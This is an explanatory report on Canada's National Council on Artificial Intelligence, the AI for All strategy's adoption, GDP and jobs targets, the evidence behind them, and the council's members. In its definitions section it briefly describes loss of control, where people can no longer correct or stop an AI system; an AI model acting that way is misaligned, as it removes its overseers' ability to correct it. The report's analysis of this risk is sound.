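# Growth targets and safety advice on Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

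## What is the National Council on AI, and what strategy does it advise on?

The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 13 people who advise the Canadian government on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it on 2 October 2026. It advises mainly on AI for All, the national AI strategy that Carney's government launched on 4 June 2026. The government had already set three growth targets in that strategy: 60 percent of businesses using AI by 2034, nearly $200 billion in added GDP, and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031.

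The council's best-known member is Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner. He helped invent modern AI and has since become a leading voice on its risks. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI systems that are safe by design.

Carney has asked the council to help Canadians adopt AI faster and to advise on making it safer. Safety advice may slow adoption, but the government sees little conflict because, it argues, people use only what they trust. This is plausible for some measures. A clinic, for example, may be more willing to buy an AI system if privacy law protects its patients' records. The argument is much less obviously true of a rule that keeps a powerful new model off the market until someone has tested it, because such a rule would delay adoption even if it were wise.

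### Some terms

Adoption here means the share of businesses that use AI to produce goods or services, which is how Statistics Canada measures it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier a year ago may be ordinary now. A single general-purpose model can translate a letter, write software and review a contract, whereas an older kind of system might only spot tumours on a scan.

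An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps by itself. A chatbot asked how to chase an unpaid invoice drafts a letter, while an agent with access to the firm's accounts and email could find every overdue invoice, write to each customer and record the replies. The agent is more useful but also riskier, because a mistake partway through can cause harm before anyone checks its work.

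AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI. The harm may come from misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. It may come from malfunction, as when a system that doctors rely on gets a dose wrong. It may also come from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Canadian ministers often use the word "safety" more broadly. When Carney spoke of risks at the June launch, his first examples were deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), unsafe chatbots, disinformation and threats to privacy (transcript in *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). These are real harms, and some are also misuse in the narrower sense, but a government could deal with all of them without addressing loss of control.

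### From the task force to the council

The strategy came out of a change in the federal government's approach to AI. Under the previous prime minister, Justin Trudeau, the industry minister could boast that Canada might be the first country to introduce legislation regulating AI. Carney created the post of AI minister and gave it to Evan Solomon, who promised not to "over-index" on regulation. Solomon said that if the United States and China had no interest in governing AI, Canada would not try to do so alone. paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, said the government had shifted in less than a year from restricting AI development to pursuing its economic opportunities.

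Solomon announced an AI Strategy Task Force on 26 September 2025, according to *Help define the next chapter of Canada's AI leadership* (2025), a University of British Columbia notice to its researchers. The task force had 28 members, and the government called the exercise a "30-day national sprint". The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), explains in *AI Strategy Task Force* that members came from industry, academia and civil society, and that each was to consult a network of contacts on an assigned theme. The themes included research and talent, adoption, commercialization, the growth of Canadian AI companies, and safe AI and public trust.

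A public consultation ran alongside the task force from 1 to 31 October. More than 11,000 people took part, and ISED analysed their answers together with 32 task force reports.

Critics objected to the task force's balance while it was still at work. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, told reporters that its makeup was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies", in a story carried by CKOM, a Saskatoon radio station. She wanted more attention to AI's effects on culture, the environment and workers. Her complaint is also relevant to the council because two of its members, Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette, sat on the task force, according to Riehl's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026).

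The government released its key findings from the consultation in February 2026, and Carney launched the AI for All strategy at Toronto General Hospital on 4 June. On launch day the Canadian Press, in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), called it a high-level document, light on timelines and details. That describes much of the text fairly, though several programs have budgets. The council followed on 2 October.

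### What AI for All proposes

The government organizes the strategy around three aims: trust, opportunity and sovereignty. A claim in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* connects them: "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians".

The strategy responds to a gap between Canada's strength in inventing AI and its businesses' limited use of it. More than 3,500 firms in Canada develop AI, and about 150,000 jobs are directly tied to it. Yet in the year to mid-2025, only 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services. Among small and medium-sized firms the share was about 8 percent, compared with 26 percent in Germany. In the government's view, a country benefits little from AI that its own farms, factories and hospitals do not use, however good its laboratories are.

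ISED says people hold back from using AI because of low literacy and low trust, which it calls "the binding constraints". It argues that people must learn to use AI before they can benefit from it, and that they won't use it unless they trust it. It cites a study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which Canada came 44th for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. Among Canadians, 34 percent think AI does society good, 36 percent think it does harm, and half see it as a threat to humanity.

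Trust gets people to adopt AI, and the other two aims, opportunity and sovereignty, are supposed to make adoption benefit Canada. Opportunity means workers and firms have the skills, money and tools to gain from AI. Sovereignty means Canada has real control over the systems it depends on. Foreign companies own most of the cloud services and computing power that Canadians use for AI, and Carney warned at the launch that others could use that dependence as a weapon. The strategy therefore emphasizes sovereign compute, which is AI computing capacity located in Canada and under Canadian control and law.

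The middle of this argument is weaker than the rest. ISED also cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78 percent of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. These firms may also distrust AI, but their stated difficulty is that they see no use for it, and a better privacy law will not change that. ISED partly concedes this, calling it "a translation problem" that practical, sector-specific applications would solve.

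The government promises to protect Canadians from harm and calls trust the strategy's "north star". But when it explains why protection and growth go together, it treats protection as a means to adoption: "Trust is not a brake on innovation". This argument is stronger for protections that customers notice than for measures against dangers the public cannot see, or for safeguards that would slow firms down without making anyone more willing to buy.

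Six pillars, two for each aim, turn all this into programs.

- Pillar 1, protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, serves trust through new privacy and online safety laws and a larger Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body, launched in November 2024, that studies AI risks and evaluates models.
- Pillar 2, empowering Canadians, serves opportunity with basic AI training open to everyone, access to "trusted AI agents" for every post-secondary student, and up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people.
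- Pillar 3, powering adoption for shared prosperity, helps smaller firms pay for AI, brings it into government services, and starts a series of "missions" with $200 million for health care.
- Pillar 4, building the sovereign foundation, covers a public supercomputer, large data centres under Canadian control, shared health data, and the recruitment of researchers.
- Pillar 5, scaling Canadian champions, gives promising AI companies capital and customers, including a $500 million fund through which Ottawa can take equity stakes.
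- Pillar 6, building partnerships and alliances, belongs under trust in the government's scheme, and its centrepiece is the Sovereign Technology Alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 to share AI models, infrastructure and safety standards.

The pillars overlap more than their division suggests. Support for research like LawZero's, for example, falls under Pillar 5, where the government presents safe AI as something Canadian companies might export. The strategy therefore treats AI safety, Bengio's field, as both a protection and an industry.

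The government also promised to keep revising the June plan, because AI "is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate". These revisions give the new council, which advises on the plan's "evolution", a chance to influence it.

### What Carney asked the council to do

The Prime Minister of Canada's release *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2 October 2026) sets out the council's mandate in two sentences. In the first, the council is to advise on how the AI for All strategy should evolve, including how to accelerate adoption, foster national champions (Canadian AI companies big enough to compete abroad) and build sovereign AI infrastructure. In the second, its members are to advise on making AI safer, protecting democracy and ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI.

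The press release mentions growth before safety, but word order in a press release is weak evidence of priorities, and Carney's own statement in the same release puts managing the risks before seizing the opportunities. The description of the council's work further down is more telling. The Prime Minister's Office says the work supports "prosperity, opportunity, and sovereignty", which are the aims of AI for All with trust replaced by prosperity. The examples that follow are economic competitiveness, adoption, government transformation, talent, research and infrastructure, with no mention of safety.

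The office promised that the council would include "world-leading experts on AI safety, governance, and oversight", and Bengio is plainly one. Safety is a formal part of the council's mandate, but the mandate describes the economic tasks more fully. Neither of its two sentences gives a rule for cases where a safety measure would slow adoption.

The council's advice will depend heavily on which questions it considers. Carney will "play an active role in setting the council's agenda", the Prime Minister's Office said in a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (2026), with particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. This could favour safety, which involves privacy, industry and national security and so is not the responsibility of any single department. Carney's role also means that the council,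 whose independence the government stresses, is more independent in the advice it gives than in the questions it considers. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, will support the members. Ministers and their departments remain accountable for policy.

BNN Bloomberg counted the National Council on AI as at least the fourth AI advisory council that the Liberal government has appointed. The oldest is the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019. An associated group, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, advises on the risks of AI systems. The government also set up a council on AI and culture in March 2026 and another on AI and work, which first met on 5 October.

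ISED says the new council will build on the work of the 2019 council and the safety group, not replace them. A spokesperson for Carney said the 2019 council concentrates more on technical advice to the minister, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Le premier ministre jouera un «rôle actif» au sein du nouveau conseil sur l'IA* (2026). The new council is to take an "all of government" approach. Two federal bodies therefore still have a mandate to advise on AI risk, and there is no public account of what happens if they disagree.

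### What the council has published

News and web searches in English and French in early December 2026, two months after the National Council on AI was announced, found coverage of the launch but no report of a meeting, no terms of reference and no advice. The council may well have met in private.

For the 2019 council, ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* sets out the council's objective and whom it advises, and ISED's *Meeting summaries* covers its meetings since November 2021. ISED points readers to both documents in its overview of the advisory bodies, but does not point to any terms of reference or meeting summaries for the new council.

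Only two months have passed, and the new council may still follow the same practice. For now, nobody outside government can tell whether its members have discussed safety or whether Carney has put it on the agenda. Any account of their likely advice has to rely on what they have said and done elsewhere.

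## What do the growth targets promise, and how well founded are they?

The adoption target is the best founded of the three growth targets. It has a date, a unit and a baseline, and Canadian businesses have so far taken up AI faster than it requires. The GDP target is inconsistent as written, because 3 percent of Canada's GDP is about $100 billion, half the figure the government gives. The jobs target counts jobs that AI may create without subtracting those it may eliminate. The government does not explain in the strategy how it arrived at any of the three targets.

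The government has also described the same figures with different degrees of commitment. In the strategy itself, ISED promises to increase adoption but only to "support the unlocking of" the GDP gain. According to the launch-day release from the Prime Minister of Canada, the strategy "targets" that gain. Carney spoke more cautiously in his speech, saying that growth "could lead to" the jobs and the rise in adoption, according to the transcript from the Prime Minister of Canada. Balu (2026) used firmer language in the Reuters report *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs*, writing that the government "expects" the 3 percent increase.

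| Target | Strategy | Launch-day release | Carney's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | "Increase" it from 12 to 60 percent by 2034 | "Increase" it from just over 12 to 60 percent by 2034 | Growth "could" raise it from 1 in 10 to "nearly two thirds" by 2034 |
| GDP | "Support the unlocking of" a 3 percent gain, nearly $200 billion, with no date | "Targets" an additional $200 billion, within five years if the date for the jobs also covers the growth | "Aims to generate" an additional $200 billion, with no date |
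| Jobs | "Help create up to 250,000" by 2031, and elsewhere a projection of "over 250,000" | 250,000 over five years, as the purpose of the growth | Growth "could" create 250,000 over five years |

In the strategy, the government promises to help create "up to 250,000" jobs but also projects "over 250,000". If AI creates 40,000 jobs by 2031, the government will have kept the promise but badly missed the projection.

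Carney's speech also reverses ISED's order of cause and effect. ISED argues that adoption will produce growth and jobs, while in the speech growth leads to adoption. This may only be loose speechwriting, but on ISED's account adoption could succeed without producing growth, so the two need separate tests.

### Adoption

The 12 percent baseline comes from the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, in which Statistics Canada asked employers about their use of AI over the previous 12 months. The share that reported using it rose from 6.1 percent in spring 2024 to 12.2 percent a year later.

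When Carney announced the target, the government's baseline of "12 percent today" was a year old. Statistics Canada had finished collecting the 2026 answers on 6 May and published them on 11 June, one week after the launch. Its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of businesses were using AI.

Reaching 60 percent by 2034 from the 2025 baseline means adding 48 percentage points in nine years, which is about 5.3 points a year, or compound growth of about 20 percent a year. The share rose 6.1 points in the first year of the series and 7.0 in the second. Canada now needs about 5.1 points a year for eight years to get from 19.2 percent to the target. If the share kept rising by 7 points a year, it would pass 60 percent in 2032, two years early.

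This extrapolation probably makes the target look easier to reach than it is. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once the firms with an obvious use for them have adopted them. In the 2026 survey, 40.0 percent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If none of them changed their minds, adoption could not exceed 60 percent, even if all the others adopted AI. In September, *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reported that 52.7 percent had no plans to use AI, although planned use had more than doubled since 2024. Many of the firms using AI in 2026 presumably saw no need for it in 2024, but the target depends on a great many more changing their minds.

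Even the leading industries are well short of 60 percent. In 2026, the share was 42.3 percent in information and cultural industries (which include publishing, film and telecommunications), 40.4 percent in finance and insurance, and 32.4 percent in professional, scientific and technical services, up only 1.8 points in a year. If every industry matched today's leader, the national share would still be only 42 percent. The lowest shares were in construction (9.2 percent), wholesale trade (7.9 percent), and agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting (4.5 percent). Agriculture is one of the strategy's five priority sectors.

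The 8 percent figure for small and medium-sized firms is harder to make sense of because it conflicts with ISED's national figure of 12 percent. ISED says that firms of this size, including the very smallest, make up 99 percent of Canadian businesses. If only 8 percent of them used AI, the national share could not exceed 9 percent, even if every large company used it. The two figures must come from different surveys or count different firms, and ISED names no source for the lower one. The comparison with Germany's 26 percent may still hold if both countries' figures come from the same source. But the gap between 8 percent and the 60 percent target is not a reliable measure of how much AI use among small firms has to grow.

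According to Statistics Canada, 19.9 percent of businesses with one to four employees used AI in 2026, slightly above the national average, compared with 27.8 percent of those with 100 or more. Since both groups were above the national average, the firms in between must have been below it. Among rural businesses, 9.9 percent used AI, compared with 21.0 percent in urban areas.

The series may become difficult to follow to 2034. Friesen described the September survey as Statistics Canada's final one, and from 2027 the agency will publish statistics on business use of AI through a new program called TechStat. If TechStat asks a different question, the share could jump or fall even if no business changes what it does. ISED's wording also leaves room for this, because one passage states the goal as 60 percent of businesses that "will have adopted AI tools". ISED also reports that nearly half of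 the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have experimented with generative AI tools, which produce text or images, as ChatGPT does. If a survey counted such experiments as adoption, Canada would immediately be most of the way to 60 percent.

Even a consistent count would measure only how many businesses use AI, not how much they use it. A bakery whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours counts the same as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims handling around AI. In 2026, 19.2 percent of businesses used AI. About a quarter of these, or roughly 5 percent of all businesses, used large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Only 13.7 percent of businesses using AI, or less than 3 percent of all businesses, had AI systems for making decisions, though this share had more than doubled in a year.

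Surveys of workers and executives also suggest that much of the use is shallow. Statistics Canada's first survey of workers about AI found that a quarter of those who used generative AI applied it to almost none of their tasks (Friesen, *StatCan's first AI workforce survey finds AI still has to prove its place*, 2026). A 2026 survey of Canadian business leaders by the accounting firm BDO found that 46 percent were experimenting with AI without a meaningful return (The Canadian Press, *AI not yielding meaningful return for nearly half of business leaders*, 2026). Most of these leaders' firms would presumably count towards the 60 percent, but they would add little to GDP until the experiments produced a return.

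### GDP

ISED equates a 3 percent increase in GDP with nearly $200 billion. Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product by income account* puts GDP in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of $3.279 trillion, and 3 percent of that is $98 billion. Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, third quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth after inflation of 1.0 percent in the second quarter and 0.5 percent in the third, so 3 percent of GDP is now about $100 billion. For 3 percent to be worth $200 billion, Canada's GDP would have to be about $6.7 trillion, twice its present size.

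The government may have meant a cumulative total. If GDP climbed steadily over five years to 3 percent above what it would otherwise have been, the gain would be 0.6 percent of GDP in the first year, 1.2 percent in the second, and so on to 3 percent in the fifth. These gains add up to 9 percent of one year's GDP, or about $295 billion, which is too much. A climb completed in three years would total 6 percent, or $197 billion, and a five-year climb that began slowly could produce the same total. A cumulative reading therefore fits only if one chooses the growth path to match the government's figure.

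Or the two numbers may come from different sources. ISED also cites estimates that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year to the Canadian economy by 2030. That amount is also "nearly $200 billion", and it is close to 6 percent of GDP. ISED does not say whether it took its figure from these estimates.

Anyone weighing growth against safety needs to know whether the promised $200 billion is an annual gain or a total over five years. A council member might argue that a rule on testing new models would cost Canada a tenth of the gain. That would be $20 billion a year if the gain is annual, but an average of $4 billion a year if it is a five-year total.

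The government has more support for the idea that AI could raise GDP by 3 percent at all. ISED expects the gain to come from labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and cites a forecast that AI will raise it by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year. Over five years that compounds to between 1.5 and 5.6 percent, so a 3 percent gain is well within the range. A gain of $200 billion a year would need productivity to grow by about 1.2 percent a year, slightly above the top of the annual forecast.

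However, ISED says the forecast describes what will happen "even before the Strategy's impacts". If AI would have raised productivity by 3 percent anyway, the government could hit its GDP target even if the strategy achieved nothing. ISED has not said how much of the gain it expects the strategy to add.

Economists disagree widely about how large AI's effect will be, as the estimates in Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) show. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points a year to Canada's labour productivity growth over a decade, which would leave productivity 4 to 12 percent higher at the end. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a rise of only 0.5 to 0.7 percent over the decade. His figure is for total factor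 productivity, which measures output from a given amount of labour and capital combined, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the different definitions are much too close to explain the gap. If Acemoglu is right, 3 percent is out of reach, whereas at the middle of the OECD's range Canada would get there in about four years.

Signal49 Research's *Going All In on Automation* (2026) estimates what very fast adoption might achieve in Canada. The think tank, formerly called the Conference Board of Canada, models the country rapidly adopting AI, robotics, autonomous vehicles, connected devices and virtual reality to their full potential. It assumes no financing trouble, regulatory delay or resistance from workers. In this scenario, GDP in 2045 is 11.7 percent, or $417 billion, above the baseline forecast. At that average pace, a 3 percent gain takes a little over five years. So if the government's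 3 percent gain is due by 2031, it is about as much as Signal49 projects from the fastest adoption it considers plausible, and Signal49's projection covers a wider set of technologies. An extra $200 billion a year by 2031 would be nearly half of Signal49's twenty-year gain in a quarter of the time.

### Does adoption make firms more productive?

These forecasts assume that firms that adopt AI produce more per hour. The most relevant Canadian test of this assumption comes from inside the government. Jiang Li of ISED and Huju Liu of Statistics Canada linked the 2019 and 2021 waves of a federal technology survey to administrative data on the same businesses. They then compared the labour productivity of firms that did and did not use AI, adding further controls one set at a time.

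Li and Liu found that AI users were 16.8 percent more productive than non-users of similar industry, size, age, capital intensity, ownership and trade activity. Because productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI, they then accounted for each firm's earlier productivity, and the gap fell to 10.2 percent. It fell to 5.1 percent, too small to distinguish statistically from zero, when they also accounted for research and development, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and technology training for staff, which tend to accompany AI. They also found no significant link between adopting AI and short-term productivity growth.

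AI may still be useful to firms despite this result. A gain of 5.1 percent would be valuable if real, and the data could not rule it out. The last set of controls may also have removed some of AI's effect, since a firm might move to the cloud and train its staff in order to use AI. The data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they cover older, weaker tools. Li and Liu warn against a pessimistic reading because gains often take time and depend on how a firm reorganizes its work.

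The study undermines the idea that persuading a firm to adopt AI is enough to raise its output. It also suggests that later adopters may get less out of the same software, because the early users were unusually well prepared. Firms that already used data analytics were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms that did not, and firms with advanced robotics were 8.1 points more likely. To reach 60 percent, the government has to draw in many firms without those advantages. Statistics Canada published the findings six weeks before the launch, and ISED, which employs one of the two researchers, did not mention them in the strategy.

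Many economists would reply that the gains are only delayed. In *From Hype to Output*, written for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, Wyonch (2026) argues that technologies used across the whole economy have often taken decades to produce measurable gains. At first, firms get modest improvements while they experiment and invest in data, skills and new ways of working. The usual precedent is the computer. American companies invested heavily in computers during the 1980s while measured productivity growth slowed, and the gains seemed to arrive only in the 1990s.

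If AI follows the same course, weak results from 2021 are poor evidence about results in 2034. But the government's dates would then also be doubtful, because a technology that takes decades to produce gains would not deliver them by 2031. Canada may also take longer than most countries. TD Economics, the research arm of a large Canadian bank, thinks lasting gains are harder to achieve in Canada than in the United States because Canada has smaller firms, more fragmented markets and weaker investment in intangible assets such as software and data. Low costs could bring the gains sooner, since firms can try today's AI tools for very little money, and TD's economists find the tools spreading faster than earlier technologies. But cheap trials also raise the adoption rate even when firms make little use of the tools.

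### Jobs

The 250,000 figure almost certainly counts the jobs AI creates without subtracting the jobs it eliminates. According to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*, reporters at a technical briefing on launch day repeatedly asked officials how many jobs AI adoption would eliminate, and the officials did not answer. An ISED spokesperson later said there was "high uncertainty on the net potential impact of AI on employment", so the department is in no position to project a net gain of 250,000.

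Solomon said job losses were too difficult to forecast, according to HRD Canada's *Ottawa won't say how many jobs AI will destroy*. That position is reasonable, but it applies equally to job creation, which the government did forecast. An official at the briefing said the government had worked through a "high adoption scenario", sector by sector, to see how many jobs would result, according to CP24's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026). A web search in early December 2026 found no published version of the scenario, so nobody outside the government can check how much adoption it assumed. If it assumed that Canada was on course for 60 percent adoption, the jobs figure is no more reliable than the adoption target.

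Journalists disagree on whether the 250,000 positions include the 90,000 jobs and placements for young people. Global News counted the 90,000 as part of the total, whereas HRD Canada's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre* treated them as separate. The strategy supports counting them separately somewhat better, since ISED lists them as different outcomes and says the government will "create" the 90,000 but "help create" the 250,000 through adoption. If they are separate, the promise is for up to 340,000 positions, but if the 250,000 includes the 90,000, businesses would have to create only 160,000 beyond the placements.

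Of the 90,000 jobs, 45,000 are to come through the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs, 35,000 through other initiatives such as Skills for Success, and 10,000 through programs run by Mitacs, which places student researchers with companies. Many of these jobs will last a summer or a school term. They may help a student find a career, but adding them to permanent jobs gives a total that means very little.

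ISED also does not define a new "AI-relevant" job. If it means jobs like the 150,000 already tied directly to AI, the total would reach 400,000 in five years. Carney's examples at the launch were broader and included a farm manager who uses AI to decide how much to plant and water. If a farm replaces a manager who lacks those skills with one who has them, the job would count as new under a broad definition, even though the farm employs no more people.

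Even if the 250,000 jobs were real, they would be hard to detect in national statistics because they would make up only about 1 percent of the employment that Signal49 forecasts for the early 2030s. Canada had already lost a net 112,000 jobs in the first part of 2026, a figure that Melissa Lantsman, deputy leader of the opposition Conservatives, used to mock the government's promises. Those losses don't indicate what AI will do by 2031, but they show how easily ordinary swings in the economy could hide a gain of 250,000 jobs or be mistaken for one.

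The jobs and GDP targets also conflict slightly. ISED expects the GDP gain to come from higher output per hour, and a firm whose staff produce 3 percent more per hour can sell 3 percent more without hiring anyone, or sell the same amount with fewer staff. New jobs appear if lower prices and higher incomes lead people to buy so much more that firms need extra workers. Economists generally expect this to happen eventually, but it may not happen by 2031.

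Signal49's economists have twice estimated how long it would take. In January 2026 they estimated that rapid adoption of AI would leave Canada with 555,000 fewer jobs than their normal forecast by 2030, but about 535,000 more by 2045, according to HRD Canada's *AI to cost Canada 555,000 jobs by 2030 before rebounding*. CP24 reported that officials at the June briefing would neither dispute nor accept this projection.

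The stress test that included robots and driverless vehicles came later that month. In this scenario, Canada has 142,000 fewer jobs in 2032 than in 2025, and 1.2 million fewer than in the baseline forecast. Unemployment peaks at 10.3 percent in 2033, compared with 5.8 percent in the baseline. Employment then recovers, helped by large increases in public spending on health care, education, infrastructure and defence, and is only 21,000 jobs below the baseline in 2045.

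These results do not predict what will happen under AI for All, because Signal49 deliberately left out most of the obstacles that slow adoption in practice and its model cannot include occupations that do not exist yet. It also held immigration fixed, which makes the unemployment peak higher. The gap between its two results for 2045 shows how much they depend on the assumptions. Still, in both exercises employment is below the normal forecast around 2031, the year by which the government promises its new jobs. The federal government's own Future Skills Program helped pay for the June exercise, which weakens Solomon's claim that such forecasts are too hard to attempt.

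### Employment so far

So far, AI has had little visible effect on total employment in Canada. In 2025, nearly 90 percent of businesses using AI reported no change in staff numbers, according to BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses*. About 6 percent said they had cut jobs because of AI, a share that held steady across two Statistics Canada surveys. That leaves at most about 5 percent that could have added staff, so the surveyed firms that hired because of AI did not clearly outnumber those that cut jobs, which is not what one would expect if adoption by itself created many jobs.

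The evidence is thin, though. The surveys count firms, not workers, so a bank that cuts 2,000 people counts the same as a shop that adds one. Statistics Canada says the number of workers displaced is unknown, and that its figures miss effects on other businesses, such as a supplier that loses orders to a competitor with AI. They may also miss new companies that exist only because of AI.

In the 2026 survey, 32.8 percent of AI-using businesses with 100 or more employees had hired people with AI-related skills, compared with 8.2 percent of those with one to four employees. Many more of the larger firms, 68.1 percent, had trained their existing staff to use AI. That may be good news for workers, but it also suggests that adoption changes existing jobs more than it creates new ones.

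Statistics Canada researchers estimated in January 2026 that AI could transform the jobs of about 60 percent of Canadian workers, HRD Canada reported. AI is likely to help workers in roughly half of those jobs and compete with them in the other half. Employment in the exposed occupations had not yet fallen faster than in other occupations. The Bank of Canada similarly sees no large-scale job losses so far in *Productivity in the age of AI* (2026), but it notes weaker hiring in exposed roles such as entry-level coding and customer service.

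The most detailed evidence on those junior roles is American. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard used résumés and job postings to follow about 62 million workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. Six quarters after firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment was roughly 9 percent lower than if it had followed the trend at other firms, while their senior employment kept rising. According to HRD Canada's account of the study, the adopters mostly did this by hiring fewer beginners, not by laying people off. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, and the pattern may not hold in Canada. If it does, a survey that asks firms whether they cut jobs would largely miss it, because a company that leaves junior posts unfilled may not count that as a cut.

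It would also matter for the 90,000 youth placements. Subsidized placements give students experience without giving employers a reason to offer them permanent junior jobs afterwards.

### The argument over the targets

The economic case for ambitious targets starts from Canada's poor productivity record. Signal49's baseline forecast implies that output per hour will grow only about 1.1 percent a year over the next two decades. If AI added another 1.1 percentage points, as in the OECD's most optimistic estimate, that rate would double, and even the bottom of the OECD's range would raise it by more than a third. Wyonch reasons that Canada does well in AI research and that Canadians are among the world's heaviest users of generative AI, but that business use remains limited. Wyonch therefore recommends that policy focus on speeding up adoption across firms and sectors, while warning that the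 payoff may take time. On this view, aiming for 60 percent makes sense even if nobody can say exactly what it will yield, because firms have to start using AI before they can reach the stage at which the gains arrive.

Critics doubt that this confidence is justified. In *Magnifica Technologia*, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, called the strategy "a declaration of belief" that pursues adoption as a matter of principle. It dismissed the forecast productivity gain of 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year as "hardly transformative". That description fits the lower figure but not the higher one, for the reason just given. The institute's complaint about evidence is stronger, since the government's own researchers had not found a clear productivity gain from AI alone. Still, the institute praised the strategy for its measurable objectives and called the strategy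 one of the best pieces of federal industrial planning in a decade.

The strategy commits $2.3 billion, according to HRD Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives says that earlier budgets had already announced most of that money. For the commitment to produce $200 billion, each federal dollar would have to yield about $87. A gain that large is conceivable if the money mainly prompts private investment, or if most of the gain would have come anyway, in which case the strategy deserves little credit.

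Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the strategy does not make clear who in government is responsible for meeting its goals. The strategy also sets no interim targets for adoption, so a government that fell behind in 2029 could still say it had five years left. Of the three figures, adoption is the one ministers can influence most directly and report most easily, so they may be tempted to raise the count for its own sake. Helping firms pay for a chatbot subscription could add many of them to the count, at much less cost than helping them reorganize their data, train their staff and change how they work. Li and Liu's results suggest that the second kind of help is what raises output.

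## Who sits on the council, and how much can its advice change?

Two of the council's 13 members have worked chiefly on AI safety or governance: Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI governance and law. Most of the others come from investment, business or government. The council can only advise, and a minister must propose any new law or spending. But its members advise the prime minister, whereas earlier AI advisory bodies mostly answered to the industry or AI minister. The closest precedent, the 2025 task force, suggests that safety advice is most likely to succeed when it fits what the government already intends to do.

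### The members

The Prime Minister of Canada released the council members' names without their roles. Most of the roles below come from Riehl and from Hemmadi (2026), in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*. The groups reflect each member's main current or most recent job.

| Member | Main role | Group | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of LawZero | AI research | Governance, as chair of a federal advisory group on AI risk |
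| Sanja Fidler | Chief executive of Veeda AI, which develops models to control machines | AI research | Business |
| Valérie Pisano | President and chief executive of Mila, a Montréal AI research institute | AI research | Business, as the institute's manager |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor working on AI alignment and governance | Law and governance | AI research |
| Ajay Agrawal | Co-founder of Creative Destruction Lab, a program for startups, and of Intrepid Growth Partners, an investment firm | Investment and finance | Academia, as a professor of management |
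| John Graham | President and chief executive of CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money | Investment and finance | Public service |
| Jordan Jacobs | Co-founder and managing partner of Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm | Investment and finance | |
| Louis Vachon | Former head of National Bank of Canada | Investment and finance | Business |
| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey | Business | |
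| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company | Business | |
| Thomas Pitfield | Senator and Carney's former principal secretary | Public service | |
| Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser | Public service | |
| Patrick Pichette | Chief executive of Digital Transformation Canada, a new federal agency | Public service | Investment, as a former venture capitalist |

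Five of the 13 members have a background in investment or banking, counting Pichette, who joined the government only in September 2026. The count of two for safety and governance depends on the definition. Thomas dealt with threats to national security, and Zatlyn's company protects websites from attack, so both know something about misuse. But they are not known chiefly for work on AI risk, and neither are the other nine members left out of that count.

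Being outnumbered would matter most if the council voted, and the government has not said whether it will. If each member advises the prime minister individually, a specialist's standing may count for more than numbers. Bengio's standing is high, and the government describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist.

### What other members have said

Agrawal and Pichette wrote submissions for the 2025 task force. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* summarizes all 348 pages of the submissions.

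Agrawal proposed five "moonshot" projects. Each would have a single objective that could help a broad range of Canadians, that nobody could reach without AI, and that private companies could not deliver. The options included cutting health care wait times, raising the share of Grade 3 pupils who meet the expected standard, and detecting air, sea or space intruders sooner. Agrawal wanted aggressive budgets tied to performance, and expected the projects to leave behind infrastructure that others could use.

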